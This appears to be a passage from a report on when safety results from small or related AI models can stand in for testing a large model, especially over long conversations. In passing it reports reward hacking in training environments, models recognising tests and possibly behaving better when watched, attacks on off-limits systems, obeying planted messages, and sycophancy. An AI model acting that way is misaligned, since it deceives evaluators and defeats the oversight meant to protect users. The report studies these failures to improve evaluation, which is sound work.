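The study did not vary context length. A researcher could extend it by testing each model after short and long conversations and counting the training examples it needs to reach the same target at both lengths. This would show whether a correction that takes few examples for short prompts takes many for long ones in larger models.

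### Where predictions from small models have worked

Some safety measurements do change predictably with size. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* fitted separate laws to detectors for six kinds of harmful or false text, and recorded its predictions for each larger model before measuring it. A detector's error, E, is the probability that it ranks a random harmful example below a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. For one type of detector, the law is

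E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × B / (B + D√N).

Here D is the number of labelled examples used to train the detector, and B is a fitted constant unrelated to Canale's burden. E(N) is the lowest error the detector can reach on a model with N parameters, and it follows a power law in N. Model size and the number of labels interact through the product D√N. To get halfway from the error of guessing to its lowest error, the detector needed about 8,200 labels on the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 240 on the largest.

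The law's predictions for the next size up were within 0.05 of the measured error in 97% of cases and within 0.02 in 72%. Extending a straight line through the two largest models in the fit came within 0.02 in 54%. Predictions improved when the fit included more model sizes. On Qwen2.5, 7 of 12 predictions were within 0.02 with three sizes, compared with 10 of 12 with six.

The interaction mattered for practical decisions. In 45 cases, the researchers asked whether collecting more labels or moving to a larger model was the cheaper way to reach a target error. Their law correctly predicted the cheaper option in 73% of cases, compared with 38% for a standard formula that adds the effects of size and data.

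Using Qwen2.5 models with up to 14 billion parameters, they also predicted that on the 32-billion-parameter model, a simple detector would be better with fewer than 9,300 labels and a more complex one would be better with more. When they measured it, the more complex detector overtook the simple one at 9,100 labels.

These are good conditions for extrapolation because error generally fell as size and labels increased, each test set had 36,000 examples, and the researchers trained every detector by the same method. None of these conditions holds by default for long conversations, and a context effect that changes sign would need a different formula.

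Extrapolating from small models has worked in other cases. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) found that accuracy on standard tests scales predictably with training compute. Canale studied small text classifiers and found that the compute needed to make a spam filter resist attacks grew as N^0.60. A fit that left out the largest size, with 2.6 billion parameters, correctly predicted the range for the compute needed at that size. Neither study varied prompt length.

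### When a proxy experiment is valid

König and colleagues offer a way to identify what could go wrong in an experiment on a proxy. They distinguish four kinds of validity. Applied to a study of long conversations, these become four questions:

- **Statistical validity.** Are there enough prompts and models to estimate the effect reliably?
- **Internal validity.** Did the supposed cause, such as model size, really produce the difference?
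- **External validity.** Does the result hold for the large model?
- **Construct validity.** Do the added text and the scoring represent the conversations and failures that matter?

When researchers train their own small models and change one thing at a time, the main risk is that their results won't hold for larger models. Developers of a 67-billion-parameter model accurately predicted its performance from models trained with a thousandth of the computing power. But scaling laws for choosing model size and the amount of training data can fail when the mix of data changes, and conclusions about which data to use can change with other training settings. König and colleagues therefore treat a stated scaling law as a claim that results will hold at larger sizes, which researchers still have to test.

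Most studies of context length use models that developers have already released, so internal validity is a bigger concern. Researchers choose how much text to add but don't control how the models of each size were trained, so they may mistake the effects of training for the effects of size.

Construct validity is still at risk when researchers test the large model itself. If they fill its context with repeated small talk instead of a real user's two-week conversation, they may precisely measure the effect of the wrong text. Testing a small model on realistic conversations can also mislead, because of a threat to external validity. Researchers could run both kinds of text on the small models to learn how much the substitution matters in those models, but whether it matters equally in the large model is again a question of external validity.

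## Deciding when the large model itself must be tested

Only a test of the large model can show how often it fails, but many decisions don't depend on that number. An evaluator may just want to know whether a new test detects sycophancy at all. A developer choosing between two training methods needs to know which is better, and can confirm the choice later. A regulator deciding whether a company may offer a model for very long conversations does need the failure rate, or at least an upper limit on it.

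### The case for each kind of test

The best reason to study small models is that researchers can use them to find causes, since varying their training, repeating experiments and inspecting their internal activity takes relatively little compute. If long conversations make a large model agree with users more often, a direct test will reveal the problem, but researchers may only be able to find out why by studying a small model. They can also study small models before the large one exists, when its training is still easy to change.

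Testing the large model directly avoids having to assume how failures change with size. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a case in which weaker models were poor substitutes. Anthropic trains its models to operate computers in simulated environments, and checks those environments for ways to earn rewards by cheating. Problems during the training of Fable 5.1 prompted a full audit, which found that about half the environments rewarded cheating or left room for it. The earlier checks had missed this partly because they used older, less capable models that couldn't find some of the ways to cheat.

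Anthropic also found that weaker models detect more of these tricks when given specially designed prompts and much more computing power per attempt. Some of the gap between a proxy and its target may therefore reflect the prompts and computing power that testers gave the proxy.

More effort won't always help, because some abilities appear suddenly. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-6 Luna and the more capable GPT-6 Sol each succeeded on one of the 22 hacking targets in Sandbox Bench, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded on ten. Someone extending the trend from Luna through Sol would have predicted no increase.

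Direct tests also have a weakness, because a more capable model may be better at recognising a test. When OpenAI reran real coding tasks with new models, the written reasoning showed signs that the model recognised a test in 2.56% of runs for GPT-5.6 Sol, 4.76% for GPT-6 Sol and 8.83% for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 0.75% in the original coding sessions. A large model may therefore get a good result partly because it behaves better when it thinks it is being tested.

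Even very long prompts are fairly cheap to send. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a price of $8 per million input tokens. A 200,000-token prompt therefore costs $1.60, and a thousand cost $1,600, not counting the model's answers and grading.

### When EU rules let one model stand in for another

The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) lets developers use evidence from one model to reduce the testing another needs. Developers of the most capable models can voluntarily follow the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It requires them all to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

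The comparison starts from a "safe reference model". This is normally a model that has passed a full risk assessment, although one released before the Code's publication can also qualify. The developer must know enough about the reference model's design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards, and must have no other reason to consider its risks unacceptable. A second model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for a particular risk if it meets three conditions:

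- The developer foresees no materially different way for the risk to arise.
- The model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from small differences that don't materially increase the risk.
- The developer knows of no difference in design, capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably make the risk materially greater, and has no other reason to expect an increase.

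The developer must also leave a wide safety margin for measurement error and missing information. A model that qualifies doesn't need independent external testing for that risk. If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

Because of the condition on benchmark scores, developers can usually apply evidence from a more capable model only to a less capable one. Results from a 7-billion-parameter model can't replace tests of a much larger model that outscores it. A talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, *The EU Code of Practice*, gives the example of a company releasing Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together. If the company shows that Opus is safe and gives the two smaller models similar safeguards, it has little extra work to do on them.

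This direction makes sense for risks that depend on ability, since a model that knows too little to help build a weapon can't do so in a long conversation either. It makes less sense for reliability, because in Prasad's study, filling the context window added the most sycophantic answers in the two smallest models. A low benchmark score is therefore no reason to expect a model to stay reliable as its context fills.

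The three conditions also don't mention context length. A known weakness in long conversations should count as a difference in tendencies, but a developer that had never tested for one might not know about it. This omission matters most for manipulation, which the Code links to conversations with many turns. A regulator could fix it by asking developers to make the comparison at the longest context each model will handle in use.

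### What developers test now

Anthropic and OpenAI both run their main safety tests on the model they release, not on a smaller one. Both also use simulated conversations. In Anthropic's version, experts describe a user's character, aims and tactics, and an older Claude model plays that user. The tested model passes only if it behaves appropriately throughout the conversation.

The table gives Anthropic's results for suicide and self-harm, with no system prompt.

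| Model | Harmless replies to single requests | Conversations handled appropriately throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 99.67% | 54% (±14) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 99.34% | 58% (±14) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 99.30% | 60% (±14) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.28% | 69% (±9) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.80% | 63% (±10) |

The model that scores best on single requests scores worst on conversations, and the two rankings are almost opposite. The margins of error are too wide to show that this reversal is real. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are also two forms of the same model, so the four-point gap between them is probably chance. But nobody could use the single-request scores to choose the best model for a long conversation.

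Context length doesn't explain all of the gap between the columns, because the simulated users also apply pressure and one bad reply fails a whole conversation. If each reply independently had a 95% chance of being safe, a model would get through ten turns without a failure only about 60% of the time. OpenAI reports the share of individual replies that are safe in its simulated mental-health conversations, so the same model could score 95% by OpenAI's measure and 60% by Anthropic's.

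Results also depend on the instructions the model is given. Fable 5.1 handled 94% of the conversations appropriately with the standard instructions that Anthropic uses on its website, compared with 60% without them. A company that writes its own instructions can't assume it will get either figure.

Neither developer's description of these tests gives the length of the conversations in tokens. OpenAI calls its mental-health conversations "extended", and plots resistance to multi-turn jailbreaks against the number of attempts, not their length. Anthropic lists very long interactions among the blind spots of its automated audit, and says Fable 5.1 still needs to improve at sustaining its judgements over a long conversation. A customer who plans to use 200,000 tokens can't tell from either description whether the results apply at that length.

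Developers sometimes rely on another model's test results instead of testing the released model. OpenAI skipped its most demanding biology tests for GPT-6 Luna because Luna had scored below the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on every easier biology test. This follows the same logic as the EU Code and is reasonable for a test of ability.

OpenAI's results show why related models are poor substitutes for the large model when testing behaviour. The table covers three tests of whether models stay within their instructions. OpenAI doesn't publish the models' sizes, but Luna is the least capable in each generation.

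| Model | Harmful outcomes in simulated office work | Attacks on an off-limits system | Obeying planted messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7% | 19.7% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5% | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 59.6% | 52% |
| GPT-6 Luna | – | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | – | 0% | 11% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 0% | 0% |

Testing only GPT-5.6 Luna would have understated Sol's attacks threefold. In the newer generation, only the middle model obeyed the planted messages, so testing even the models on either side of it would have missed the problem. OpenAI adds that a score of zero doesn't show that a model will respect every limit elsewhere. These tests didn't vary context length, but they give no reason to expect its effect to be easier to predict.

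Direct results also go out of date quickly. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 ten weeks after publishing its results for Fable 5.1, so those results are now proxy evidence for anyone using the new model.

### A worked case

Suppose a 7-billion-parameter model gives sycophantic answers to 4% of test questions at a context length of 4,000 tokens. A company wants to use a much larger model in conversations of up to 200,000 tokens.

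The first thing to check is how precise the 4% failure rate is. If it comes from 40 failures in 1,000 independent questions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 5.4%. With 4 failures in 100, it runs from 1.6% to 9.8%.

| Claim | Does the result support it? |
|---|---|
| The test can detect sycophancy | Yes, if people who check the failures agree with the grading |
| A user's false claim can change a model's answer | Yes, if the model answers the same questions correctly without the claim |
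| The large model also fails about 4% of the time at 4,000 tokens | No, because its size and training differ |
| Longer conversations make sycophancy more common, or less common | No, because the test used only one length |
| A remedy that works on the small model will work on the large one | No, because defences can help small models much more |

A test of the small model at one length is not enough to determine how its failure rate changes with length, and the change could be large. Going from 4,000 to 200,000 tokens doubles the length between five and six times. The small model's failure rate would fall to 2.2% if each doubling multiplied the odds of failure by 0.9, but would rise to 10.4% if each doubling multiplied them by 1.2. The large model's failure rate could change with length in a different way.

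More tests of the small model wouldn't settle whether to deploy the large one. Many small models can't accept 200,000 tokens. The company could fit a trend across several sizes and lengths, but it would still have to extrapolate a long way, whereas testing the large model directly would cost a few thousand dollars.

The smallest set of tests that would settle the decision uses only the large model:

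1. Before testing, choose the highest acceptable failure rate. In this example it is 5% at every length.
2. Set up the model exactly as customers will use it, with the same instructions, thinking mode and handling of old messages.
3. Ask 1,000 questions at each of three lengths: 4,000, 50,000 and 200,000 tokens. The text before each question should resemble the conversations that customers will have.
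4. Approve the model only if the whole 95% confidence interval is below 5% at every length. With 1,000 independent questions, that allows at most 36 failures per length.

The test should include the shorter lengths because every long conversation starts short, and the longest prompt doesn't always produce the worst performance, as the results for user profiles showed. The 254 million input tokens would cost about $2,030 at Fable 5.2's price.

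A thousand questions per length are enough if the model's true failure rate is well below the limit. A model with a true failure rate of 2% would almost certainly pass, but one with a rate of 4%, which is still within the limit, would pass at any given length only about 30% of the time. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 3,500 questions per length.

Finding realistic conversations may be harder than paying for the tests. If the company has only 50 long conversations and asks 20 questions after each, the answers won't be fully independent. With m questions per conversation and a correlation of ρ between answers after the same conversation, the effective number of questions is

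n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

Even a correlation of 0.05 would reduce 1,000 questions to the equivalent of about 513.

The company could place test questions after real conversations from an earlier product, if its customers' privacy terms allow this. However, another model would have written the replies in those conversations, and the new model might behave differently after its own replies. OpenAI took a similar approach when it reran real coding tasks. It gave GPT-6 Sol 50,319 tasks from its employees' work and found 42 serious problems, compared with 66 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warns that its employees' tasks differ from those of outside customers.

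If the large model passes at 4,000 and 50,000 tokens but fails at 200,000, the company could still use it by limiting conversations to 50,000 tokens. It could also have software summarise older messages and then test that version. To look for a better remedy, it could repeat the 200,000-token test with neutral text, which would show whether length or content caused the failures. Researchers could then try many remedies on the small model, which needs less compute, before confirming the best one on the large model.

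The same reasoning suggests that regulators should require a developer either to show results at the longest context it offers or to limit the context to a length it has tested. Evidence from smaller models can help determine which kinds of conversation to test, but it shouldn't replace testing the large model when failures could seriously harm people.

### What a report should state

Readers can judge an extrapolation only if the report gives the facts behind it. The table lists what to include, with invented entries for the 7-billion-parameter result.

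| Fact | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and size | Exact version; 7 billion parameters, all active for each token |
| Context length | 4,000 tokens, or 3% of the context window |
| Added text | 20 turns of neutral chat about cooking, written by another model |
| Post-training | Instruction-tuned by distillation from a larger model |
| Thinking mode | Off; all earlier replies stayed in the context |
| Instructions | Full text of the system prompt |
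| Result | 40 failures in 1,000 questions; 95% interval 3.0% to 5.4% |
| What counts as a failure | One answer that endorses the user's false claim |
| Held-out prediction | None |

Researchers who use this result to predict a larger model's behaviour should say that the prediction is untested. If they did hold back a model or a context length to test their predictions, they should give each prediction, its interval and the measured result, including any predictions that failed.

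For multi-turn tests, the report should give the number of turns as well as tokens, and count failures both per reply and per conversation. It should list the failure rate at every length, because an average over short and long conversations could hide a rise at the longest lengths. It should measure length after any summarising of the history.
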